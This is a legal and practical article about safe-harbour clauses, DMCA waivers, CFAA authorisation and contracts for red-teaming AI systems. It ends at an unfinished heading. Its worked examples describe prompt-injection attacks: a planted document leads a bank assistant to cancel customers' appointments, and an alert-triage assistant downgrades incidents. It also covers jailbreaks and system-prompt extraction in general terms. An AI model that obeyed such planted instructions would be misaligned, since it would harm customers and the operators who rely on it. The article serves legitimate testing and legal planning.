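# Safe-harbour and DMCA-waiver clauses in contracts for testing AI models

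## Who tests AI models and what legal risks they run

Safe-harbour clauses and DMCA waivers are promises that companies make to people who test their AI systems for flaws. Under a safe-harbour clause, the company agrees to treat testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, as long as the tester acts in good faith and follows stated conditions. Under a DMCA waiver, the company gives up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that, among other things, forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

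Testers ask for these clauses because their work looks like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will produce hate speech types much the same requests as someone who wants hate speech. US law gives the company behind the chatbot several grounds to object.

### Tester, deployer and provider

Three parties usually have a stake in a test. The tester is the person or firm that looks for flaws. The provider is the company that built the model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that runs a product built on the model.

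Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model and hires a security firm to test it. The bank is the deployer, OpenAI is the provider and the security firm is the tester. The bank wrote the assistant's system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before anything a customer types, and holds the customer records the assistant can look up. OpenAI holds the model's weights, the numbers learnt in training that the model uses to produce its answers, and sets the terms of use. The security firm has a contract with the bank, but it may have no agreement with OpenAI, or only the standard terms that every account holder accepts.

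OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, so a test of ChatGPT involves two parties, OpenAI and the tester, instead of three. Testers include security firms, academics, journalists, and sometimes people whose own work is at stake. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an artist who examined the image generator Midjourney and found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

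### What a test involves

To test an AI model, a tester usually opens an account, sends the model requests and studies the answers, without breaking into any system. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the tester repeats it, changes the wording or the language, and counts how often the model fails. A failure might be a racist answer, a false statement about a real person, or private information from the model's training data. Often the tester is checking a guardrail, which is a filter, hidden instruction or training step meant to prevent such answers. If the model can also open files, search databases or send messages, the tester checks whether it can do more than its operator meant to allow.

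People in the field call this red teaming. The term comes from computer security, where, as Longpre and colleagues explain, a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker. AI researchers use it for testing for a wider range of flaws, including bias and harmful output, whether or not the tester has permission.

How a provider releases its model affects the tester's risk. If the provider publishes the weights, a researcher can download them and run tests on a private machine, without an account that the provider could close. The best-known commercial models run only on their providers' servers, so testers need an account. Outsiders also cannot see what these models tell other users, as they could see posts on a social network. Longpre and colleagues point out that AI companies therefore have more control over who studies their products than search engines or social networks had.

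### A signed contract or a public policy

The two clauses appear in two settings. The first is a hired tester's contract, where they accompany the scope, dates and fee. *Legal, Ethics, and Disclosure for AI Security Testing*, an undated and anonymous training module for engineers, lists terms for such a contract, including the systems and model versions in scope, compliance with the provider's terms, permitted techniques, the handling of findings that other people could misuse, data storage and incident reporting. It also lists a "DMCA / anti-circumvention waiver" for tests in which the tester must get past a technical access control. An anonymous teaching text is weak evidence of how often real contracts contain the waiver, but it does show what the waiver is for.

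Both providers and deployers hire testers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects outside red-teamers through an application process and commissions work from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues welcome such programmes but consider them insufficient, because the company chooses its own testers and can favour people whose views it likes.

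The other setting is a public policy, which any researcher may rely on without signing anything or knowing anyone at the company. It is usually part of a vulnerability disclosure policy, a document that tells outsiders which systems they may test, how to report a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it. IBM's policy for security research (IBM 2025) covers researchers who access a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw in good faith, use the results mainly to promote security or safety, and work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the minimum steps needed to prove that a flaw exists. Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company.

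Hired testers can negotiate the wording of a clause before starting work, while independent researchers have to accept a company's public policy as written or, if it hasn't published one, its standard terms of use.

### The sources of legal risk

Five kinds of claim or demand account for most of the exposure that these clauses address.

- Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work without the copyright owner's authority. How far this reaches a model's guardrails is a question of its own.
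- Section 512 of the DMCA sets up the takedown notice, a demand that an online host remove material because it infringes copyright. A tester might meet one after publishing a system prompt or a piece of a company's code.
- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. As it stands in the U.S. Code, it covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information; prosecutors can bring charges, and in some circumstances the injured party can sue.
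- Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep so. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), acquiring it through theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy is misappropriation, while reverse engineering is not in itself an improper means. Weights and system prompts are the likeliest subjects of a claim.
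- Breach of terms of use is a contract claim. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of the leading providers prohibited many ordinary red-teaming methods, and a provider that detects a breach can close the tester's account or sue.

One set of prompts can lead to most of these claims at once. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen medical credentials to get into its AI tool and had then prompted the tool to reveal its system prompts. The complaint included claims of trade-secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract and hacking to reach copyrighted material. The case shows which claims a company is likely to bring when someone extracts hidden instructions, but it is a poor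 guide to how a court would treat safety research, because Pathway was a competitor and not a good-faith tester.

No court decided whether those claims were sound. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway, and planned to press the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. In that suit, OpenEvidence gave up its trade-secret claim but kept others, including computer fraud and breach of contract. Doximity denied the allegations and countersued. A federal judge in Massachusetts let both sides' claims go ahead in January 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, a Chinese-language news report. The companies were still exchanging evidence when they settled in October. Hughes (2026) also covers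 the settlement in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

### Two parts of one statute

Two of the five risks come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and they work differently. Section 1201 prohibits bypassing access controls, whatever the person does afterwards. The U.S. Copyright Office's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* gives the example of a person who bypasses a streaming service's password system. The statutory text, in the Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, separately prohibits making or supplying tools designed mainly to bypass such controls. Section 1201 therefore matters to a tester during the test, and again if the tester shares the software used in it.

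Section 512 concerns material that is already online. Under the procedure described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a copyright owner notifies the website or other service that hosts the material. The host promptly removes it, without needing a judge's approval, and tells the person who posted it. That person can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. If section 512 affects a tester, it does so after the test, when the findings are on a blog or a code-sharing site.

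The term "DMCA waiver" is imprecise because it can mean a promise about circumvention claims under section 1201 or about takedown notices. The training module's version covers only section 1201, as does the template promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted for AI companies, under which a company would make no DMCA claim "for circumventing technological measures". A company could sign either one and still send a takedown notice against the tester's published report, so a tester who wants protection from takedowns too needs wording that covers them.

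"Safe harbour" has two meanings. In section 512, it is the protection that online hosts receive from copyright liability for their users' postings, in return for removing material on request. That protection does not help testers. In a testing contract or disclosure policy, a safe harbour is a promise from the company whose system is being tested.

### How the safe-harbour idea reached AI

Safe harbours began in software security. People who reported flaws in other companies' products sometimes received legal threats, so some companies published statements that they would treat good-faith research as authorised. Public bodies encouraged the practice. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, traces its wording to guidance from the US Department of Justice and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, among others. In 2022 the department adopted a policy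 that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. HackerOne introduced a standard text for companies, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in the same year.

These protections were about security flaws, such as one that let an outsider take over another user's account. They often did not cover a researcher who showed that a chatbot gave racist answers or that its guardrails failed under pressure, because those flaws lay in what the model produced and involved no unauthorised access.

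In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter, along with the paper by Longpre and colleagues, asking AI companies for two commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. The second was what they called a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing such research. They wanted this because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. Part of the design came from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media platforms. The Knight First Amendment Institute announced the letter on its blog. More than 350 people signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

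The paper addresses the worry that people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers. It proposes that protection depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. The campaign had an early, partial success when OpenAI, after reading a draft of the paper, extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety, although the paper still describes the scope as unclear.

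The same circle also tried to change the law. In June 2024 Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to Congress for protecting good-faith AI safety research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Another effort sought an exemption from section 1201 for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on such exemptions every three years, refused it on 28 October 2024 (HackerOne, *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*). In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the Copyright Office's reasoning that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. The refusal still left testers without an exemption of their own, and so more dependent on companies' voluntary promises.

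On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt this standard text agree, in outline, to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to refrain from legal action over it. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 language had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne applies its older security text to new programmes by default, but organisations must opt in to the AI text, which covers only AI systems they own or control.

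## Where a penetration-testing statement of work falls short

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find out whether a real attacker could get in. Security firms did this long before chatbots existed, and the usual contract still reflects that work. Its statement of work sets out what the firm will test, when, and what it will deliver. Its rules of engagement list permitted and forbidden methods and the people to call if something goes wrong. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, describes these rules as "detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties settle before a test begins.

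A tester needs the contract mainly as proof of permission. cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a chapter in a handbook for AI testers, warns that anything outside the agreed scope is unauthorised access. A court might not always agree, but a tester who goes outside the scope loses the simplest defence to a legal claim, which is that the client gave permission. An AI test can go outside the scope without anyone noticing, because penetration-testing terms describe machines and break-ins, while the tester is studying the model's answers.

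### What the standard documents contain

A long-standing reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-115, in which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, provide a template for rules of engagement. Together with the guide's advice on planning, it covers these points:

- Scope: the systems the firm may test, identified by IP address (a machine's number on a network), and an "exclude list" of systems it must leave alone.
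- Permission: the signatures of the test team's leader and the client's senior management. If another company's network houses some of the systems, that company usually has to consent in writing too.
- Methods: the techniques and tools the testers may use, and a statement of what they may not do that "leaves no room for interpretation".
- Time: dates and hours, often outside busy periods and never during an upgrade.
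- Incidents: when testing must stop, whom the testers call, and who can let them resume.
- Data: how the firm stores, encrypts, sends and finally destroys what it collects. Some clients bar outside firms from keeping anything after the final report.
- Severity: the guide points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale for software flaws.
- Report and retest: a list of flaws with recommended fixes, then a second test to check that the fixes work.

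The guide also expects lawyers to add an indemnity or a limit on liability, and often a non-disclosure agreement.

Commercial documents follow the same pattern. The scope section of *Rules of Engagement*, a template from the consulting firm RMA Security, has blanks for IP ranges, domains, cloud accounts and web applications. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* permits low-volume port scanning, which reveals the network services a machine offers, and limits one form of password guessing to a single attempt per account per hour.

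### Scope, permission and methods

A list of addresses is a poor description of an AI test because the system's behaviour may be flawed even when every machine on the list is secure. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security staff. Without stealing a password or altering a server, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the assistant later reads. The assistant follows them, downgrades a serious alert and never passes it to a human analyst.

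Allahbakhsh and colleagues would therefore start from what the system must never do. In their example, the assistant must not downgrade or close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation. A tester can try to break a rule like that, and both sides can tell whether the attempt worked.

Contracts for AI tests can still define scope the way older penetration-testing contracts do. The sample in cph-sec's handbook authorises tests on three named endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) in a staging copy of the product, and excludes the live version. That protects real customers, but a staging copy may have different instructions, documents or tools, and so behave differently. *AI security testing*, guidance from the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software-security non-profit OWASP, recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as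 the live product. Scarfone and colleagues made a similar point about ordinary software in 2008, when they wrote that differences between test and live systems cause testers to miss flaws.

The old template's rule about permission to test other companies' networks fits a hosted model well, since every prompt runs on the provider's servers. But a client may think of the model as a component of its own product and never ask the provider for permission. cph-sec's checklist calls for sign-off from the client's technical, legal and executive staff, but has no line for the model's provider. The first question in a scoping guide published by the Cloud Security Alliance is whether the client uses an established provider's model through an API (the connection that lets one company's software use another's). The provider's consent is a separate requirement that the client cannot meet by signing its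 own contract.

A list of permitted methods that includes "exploitation of vulnerabilities" leaves it unclear whether a tester may ask a chatbot to play a villain, repeat a refused request in another language, or plant a misleading document for it to find. A ban on social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, can also rule out useful tests. Some AI products require an employee to approve important actions, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether false urgency or a flood of approval requests wears that employee down. cph-sec's sample rules put social engineering of staff out of scope, so a tester working under them could not run that test.

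The choice of methods also limits what a test can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a test of a physical bank's security, where lockpicks help a team test the doors but may make employees suspicious of a tester trying to talk their way in.

### Bias, harmful output and severity

Many contracts define a finding as a security vulnerability. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, said that traditional frameworks are built on the assumption that "a bug is a bug", while an AI flaw could be an unintended bias, a privacy leak or a way around a safety feature. A privacy leak fits the contracts' definition well enough, but bias often falls outside it, as it often fell outside the early safe harbours.

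OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) describes a test of a carmaker's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about the legal blood-alcohol limit for driving, the chatbot gave the limits of English-speaking countries. Someone driving in Japan could rely on that answer and break the law. CVSS is poorly suited to rating this flaw because it measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the wrong answer caused none. OWASP's suggested scale rates "significant ethical or operational impacts" as high severity, just below immediate dangers to safety or security.

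Specialists disagree about which failures security testing of AI should cover. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as a penetration only if an adversary could realistically cause it and it defeats a stated purpose of the system. They would leave a chatbot that gives wrong answers without being attacked to quality assurance. OWASP includes bias and toxic output in red teaming, whether or not an attacker is involved. The narrower definition keeps a security report from filling up with ordinary mistakes, while the broader one suits a client that wants to know whether its product treats customers fairly. Either can work in a contract, but the parties have to choose one, because a tester with permission to look for "security vulnerabilities" cannot safely assume that the permission covers bias.

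### A changing model and uncertain results

The time window is set on the assumption that the client controls changes to the system. A company can postpone an upgrade of its own web server until testing ends, but not a provider's update to a hosted model. If the update arrives halfway through a two-week test, the two weeks' results describe different models. Some providers sell access to fixed, dated versions, which helps, but they may still change the filters around those versions.

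Even without an update, the model's varying answers make flaws easy to miss. Suppose a prompt produces a forbidden answer in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a tester who tries the prompt once has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, rising to about 40% with 50 attempts and 95% with 300.

A test that finds no failures also doesn't rule them out. If a prompt produces no failures in 300 attempts, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent it 1,000 times would succeed about ten times. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* notes that people often treat a red-team result as a guarantee when it only indicates how a model might fail.

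A statement of work therefore needs to specify the number of attempts and the threshold for reporting a vulnerability. OWASP's guide gives the example of flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds after 15 attempts, but adds that a single success may be enough for prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail, and warns against dismissing a rare failure if its consequences would be serious. A bank might tolerate a rude reply in one conversation out of a thousand, but not an unauthorised payment at the same rate.

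Retesting an AI model after a fix can raise two problems. Scarfone and colleagues advise that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test as a "mirror copy", but nobody can repeat it exactly if the provider has replaced the model. There may also be no complete fix. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known remedy, so the practical response is to add safeguards around the model and make attacks harder. A contract that makes payment depend on the flaw's disappearance may set a condition that nobody can meet.

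### Output and findings that are dangerous to hold

In an ordinary penetration test, the sensitive data mostly belongs to the client, such as network diagrams, passwords and customer records. Encrypting it during the test and destroying it afterwards protects it reasonably well. In an AI test, the model can produce new dangerous material, such as working instructions for fraud. The tester needs to keep the transcripts, model version, settings and number of attempts as evidence, or nobody can check the result. A requirement to destroy everything after the final report would remove that evidence, but some output may be unlawful to keep even if the client agrees.

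The material can also harm the people who read it. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to the one content moderators face, and recommend limiting testers' exposure and offering recovery services when a test involves psychological harm. The NIST template has no section for these protections.

The test report can also create legal trouble for the client. AI red teams often look for outputs that could expose the company to legal claims, according to IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. The client may therefore want to involve its lawyers from the start, in the hope that legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers from disclosure in court, will cover the findings.

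Confidentiality is harder to settle because a prompt that defeats a model's safety training may work on many products that use the same model, and sometimes on other models, whereas a misconfigured server at one bank mainly concerns that bank. The finding is then valuable to criminals, to the provider and to every other company using the model. A standard non-disclosure agreement forbids the tester to share it with anyone the client has not approved, including the provider, which may be the only company able to fix the underlying weakness.

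Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported to OpenAI a way of extracting training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues argue that better coordination might have prevented this. Their list of duties for clients and testers includes deciding in advance who will report a flaw to other affected companies, and allowing publication after a grace period.

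### A bank chatbot, action by action

These gaps combine in the example of the bank introduced earlier, whose customer-service assistant runs on an OpenAI model. Suppose the assistant also has a tool that searches the bank's fee tables, policies and customer letters, and an outside vendor's tool that books and cancels branch appointments.

When a customer types a question, the bank's server adds the system prompt and any relevant passages from its documents, then sends the whole text to OpenAI. The model returns either an answer or a request to use the booking tool, and the bank's server passes any such request to the vendor. One question can therefore involve computers belonging to three companies.

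A bank hires a security firm under its usual contract. The scope lists the addresses of the bank's web servers, chat page and document store. The contract permits port scanning, password guessing and exploiting security vulnerabilities, but only in the evenings for two weeks. It also provides for CVSS scores, encrypted storage, deletion after the final report, one retest and a non-disclosure agreement. Only the bank and the firm sign it.

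| Test action | Whose systems it reaches | Does the old contract cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the web server behind the chat page | Bank | Yes |
| Use one customer's login to search for another customer's letters | Bank | Yes; this is an ordinary access fault |
| Upload a document containing hidden instructions | Bank | Only if the testers may create files |
| Ask questions until the assistant obeys the hidden instructions | Bank and OpenAI | At the bank only |
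| Ask for loan advice in different dialects and compare the answers | Bank and OpenAI | No; bias is not a security vulnerability |
| Try to make the model write a script for defrauding customers | Bank and OpenAI | No; the target is OpenAI's safety training, and OpenAI has given neither consent nor a DMCA waiver |
| Send malformed requests directly to the booking tool | Vendor | No; the vendor has not consented |
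| Persuade the assistant to cancel another customer's appointment | Bank, OpenAI and vendor | At the bank only |
| Store transcripts of harmful answers | Testing firm | In part; the contract has rules for storage but none for unlawful content |
| Warn OpenAI about a prompt that defeats its safety training | None | No; the non-disclosure agreement forbids it |
| Repeat the test after a fix | Bank and OpenAI | At the bank only, and the model may have changed |

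Most of the table uses the hidden-instruction test as its example. The firm uploads a document about mortgage fees that contains an instruction for the assistant to cancel the customer's next appointment. The testers, using accounts the bank has set up for them, then ask about mortgage fees 200 times. In 12 of those attempts, the assistant finds the document, follows the instruction and sends a cancellation to the vendor. The assistant already had permission to use the booking system, so nobody has broken into it.

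The bank responds by adding a warning to the system prompt, which is a weak fix because OWASP AI Exchange cautions that such instructions do not reliably stop injected commands. In the retest, the assistant cancels appointments in 5 of 200 attempts. The failure rate has fallen from 6% to 2.5%, but if nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If OpenAI updated the model between the two tests, that could also explain the drop. A stronger fix would be to have the booking system refuse any cancellation until the customer confirms it on a separate screen, whatever the model requests. The firm could test that control directly, with the vendor's permission.

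### What the old documents still do well

The first two rows of the table cover ordinary security work, which is often important. An AI product still depends on servers, passwords and databases, and an attacker who can read every customer's letters through a badly protected index does not need to manipulate the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider conventional testing necessary for AI systems and intend their own method to supplement it.

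Sinha and colleagues argue that AI testers should adopt the practices of penetration testers, including formal rules of engagement. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the parties would settle such rules, and none of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute similarly found AI red teaming fragmented and short of standard methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also urges AI testers to learn from cybersecurity's decades of testing and reporting.

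Others want separate institutions for AI flaws, with their own reporting centres and reward programmes, because they fear that security conventions will impose the wrong structure on a young field. For a contract, the case for extending the penetration-testing statement of work is stronger. The bank needs rules about incidents, contacts and data either way, and one set of rules is easier to follow when a single attack passes through a web server, a model and a booking tool.

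The bank could close several of the gaps by hosting the model itself. If it downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own servers, prompts no longer go to a provider and the model changes only when the bank changes it. The firm can repeat a test on the same version, and can often hold constant the randomness in the model's choice of words. The licence may still restrict some uses, and the booking vendor still has to consent. The dialect comparison remains outside the definition of a security vulnerability, and harmful transcripts are no safer to keep. The bank can add safeguards to its own copy, but, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a developer cannot repair weights that other people have already downloaded.

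If the bank stays with a hosted model, it can attach an AI schedule to the old contract. tairc's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends identifying the exact system under test, the testers' authority over connected systems and the conditions for stopping. OWASP's guide adds restrictions on content, monitoring of output and a way to restore the system to its earlier state. The bank's schedule would record the model version, system prompt, documents and tools. It would state that the assistant must never cancel an appointment without the customer's confirmation, and would set the number of attempts and the failure rate that counts as a finding. It would also name bias as a subject of the test, permit planted documents, limit who may read harmful transcripts, require a new baseline if the model changes, and allow the firm to report flaws to OpenAI.

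This detail also matters when choosing a firm. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a firm can test how a system behaves or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, requests designed to make a model ignore its rules. A statement of work that promises only "AI red teaming" would let either kind of firm claim to have done the job. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists warning signs for buyers.

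A schedule between the bank and the testing firm can settle all these points except the missing signatures, because the bank can permit tests only of its own servers and documents. OpenAI has to permit tests of the model, and the vendor has to permit tests of the booking system.

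## Whose permission the tester needs

A client can permit tests only of what it controls, so the tester of an AI product may need permission from several companies. Testing without permission may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which liability depends on whether a person had authorisation to use a computer. It may also breach a provider's terms of use, which the provider can enforce against conduct that the CFAA doesn't cover.

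### What authorisation means under the CFAA

The CFAA forbids access "without authorization" and access that exceeds authorisation. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* does not define authorisation, but it defines exceeding it as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". A first offence of this kind usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so testers who work for a fee cannot count on the lower limit.

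For years, US appeals courts disagreed about whether someone with a valid login broke this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. The request was an FBI sting. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

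The justices reversed the conviction by six votes to three, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition. She read "not entitled so to obtain" as "not entitled to obtain by using a computer that one may access". Suppose an employee's login opens Folder Y but not Folder X. The employee violates the CFAA by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y, even for a forbidden reason. Van Buren's login opened the licence-plate records, so obtaining them with a bad motive did not violate the CFAA.

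Justice Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular area inside it. She warned that the government's broader reading would make employees criminals for sending personal email on a work computer against their employer's rules.

In a footnote, Justice Barrett, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, declined to decide whether only technical limits, such as a password, can close off part of a system, or whether a contract or policy can too. The law professor Orin Kerr had urged the court to count only technical limits.

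Much of an AI tester's exposure under the CFAA depends on the question in that footnote. Suppose a tester has an ordinary account with a provider whose terms forbid attempts to make the model write fraud scripts. If only technical limits count, the tester was allowed in, and a CFAA claim over the prompts looks weak. If contracts count too, the wording of the terms may matter. A rule about what users may ask resembles the police department's rule about what officers could search for, and breaking that rule was not enough to convict Van Buren. A ban on opening accounts for testing looks more like a limit on access.

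The case is harder when a tester obtains hidden information. Suppose a tester asks a bank's assistant for another customer's letters and receives them. The bank would argue that the letters were off limits and that the tester used the assistant to bypass that restriction. The tester could reply that the bank gave the assistant access to the letters and opened the assistant to every customer. Van Buren's case involved a database with conventional logins, so it doesn't settle who is right.

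Winning the CFAA argument may not be enough, as a dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn shows. hiQ, a data company, used automated software to copy public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld an early order in hiQ's favour, reasoning that the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access probably didn't cover pages open to everyone. Later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Commercial models usually require an account, so their testers have a weaker CFAA argument than hiQ had and face the same contract problem.

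Permission to enter a system also differs from permission to cause damage. A separate part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. A tester who tricks an assistant into cancelling a real appointment has changed a record, possibly on a vendor's computer. The written permission should therefore specify which records the tester may alter, and test records are the safest choice.

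### How much loss a company must show to sue

A company that suffers damage or loss can sue under the CFAA, but usually only if the loss comes to at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable costs of responding to an offence, assessing damage and restoring a system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. The company must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

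The threshold is low. If a provider's engineers cost $150 an hour, 34 hours spent investigating strange traffic from a test would cost $5,100, which is enough to pass it. A company that wins its case can recover compensation and can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop.

Those hours are less certain to count if the test broke nothing. Barrett observed that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and a tester could argue that harmless prompts cause none. The provider could reply that the Act's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence. A contract can avoid this dispute by requiring that the provider's security staff be told in advance which accounts the testers will use, so that they don't spend hours investigating the test.

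Loss or damage of any size, even below $5,000, can support a suit if the conduct caused physical injury, threatened public health or safety, or could have changed someone's medical diagnosis or treatment. The $5,000 threshold therefore gives less protection to a firm testing a hospital's assistant on live records than to one testing a shop's assistant.

A claim for breach of terms of use has no $5,000 minimum.

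### One product with several owners

The deployer's permission covers its own parts of the product and whatever use of the other parts its contracts allow.

| Component | Who usually controls it | What the deployer can permit | Further consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page, system prompt and documents | Deployer | Tests of all of them | None from the provider |
| Hosted model and its built-in guardrails | Provider | Use that the provider's terms allow | Provider, for anything beyond those terms |
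| Rented servers and storage | Cloud host | Tests of the deployer's own software and data, within the host's rules | Host, for shared equipment or restricted methods |
| Booking, payment or search tool | Tool vendor | Ordinary requests through the deployer's account | Vendor, for attacks on the tool |
| Downloaded model on the deployer's own machines | Deployer, subject to the developer's licence | Tests of its own copy | Developer, if the licence restricts the test |

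In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission was no longer enough for Power Ventures to access their Facebook accounts once Facebook had withdrawn its own permission. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts and messages from several social networks, and Facebook users had let it into their accounts. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures continued. The court found that access after the letter violated the CFAA, but added that a breach of terms of use would not by itself have been a violation.

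A testing firm that uses its client's account is in a similar position to Power Ventures, although that ruling came before Van Buren's case and Power Ventures was a business, not a safety tester. The client can lend the account, but the provider runs the servers and can withdraw access. If the provider objects in writing, the firm takes a serious risk by continuing with only the client's permission.

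### Why a deployer cannot waive the provider's terms

Terms of use contain promises made to the provider, so only the provider can release someone from them. A deployer can promise not to bring its own claims against a tester, but it cannot waive the provider's claims.

The consequences depend on whose account the tester uses. If the tester uses the deployer's account, the provider may treat the test prompts as the deployer's conduct. If the provider then suspends the account, the live product can stop working for every customer. If the tester uses their own account, they have accepted the provider's terms directly, and the deployer isn't a party to that agreement. An indemnity from the deployer could cover some of the tester's costs in a dispute, but it would not reopen a closed account.

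Longpre and colleagues explained in 2024 that usage policies forbid some requests even when the answer would be legal, and that breaking a usage policy also breaks the terms of service. A tester can therefore breach the agreement just by sending a red-team prompt, whatever they plan to do with the answer.

Three providers' published terms from 2024 and 2025 show the pattern:

- **OpenAI:** The consumer terms of December 2024 forbade users to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations, to reverse engineer the models, or to extract output automatically. The ban on reverse engineering gave way where the law required.
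- **Anthropic:** The usage policy barred people from bypassing guardrails to obtain harmful output unless Anthropic had authorised it beforehand. The consumer terms banned reverse engineering, and allowed automated access only through an API key (a credential for software) or with Anthropic's explicit permission.
- **Google:** The general terms of May 2024 treated jailbreaking and prompt injection as abuse, except within Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. They also restricted reverse engineering to extract trade secrets, and automated access that ignored a website's instructions to software.

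In the Anthropic and Google texts, the exception for testing depended on the provider's own approval or programme, so a deployer could not grant it. Providers revise these documents often, and business customers usually sign different ones, so the parties should rely on the terms in force on the first day of a test, not the 2024 and 2025 wording. They should save a dated copy of those terms and of any usage policy the terms incorporate.

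### Three ways to close the gap

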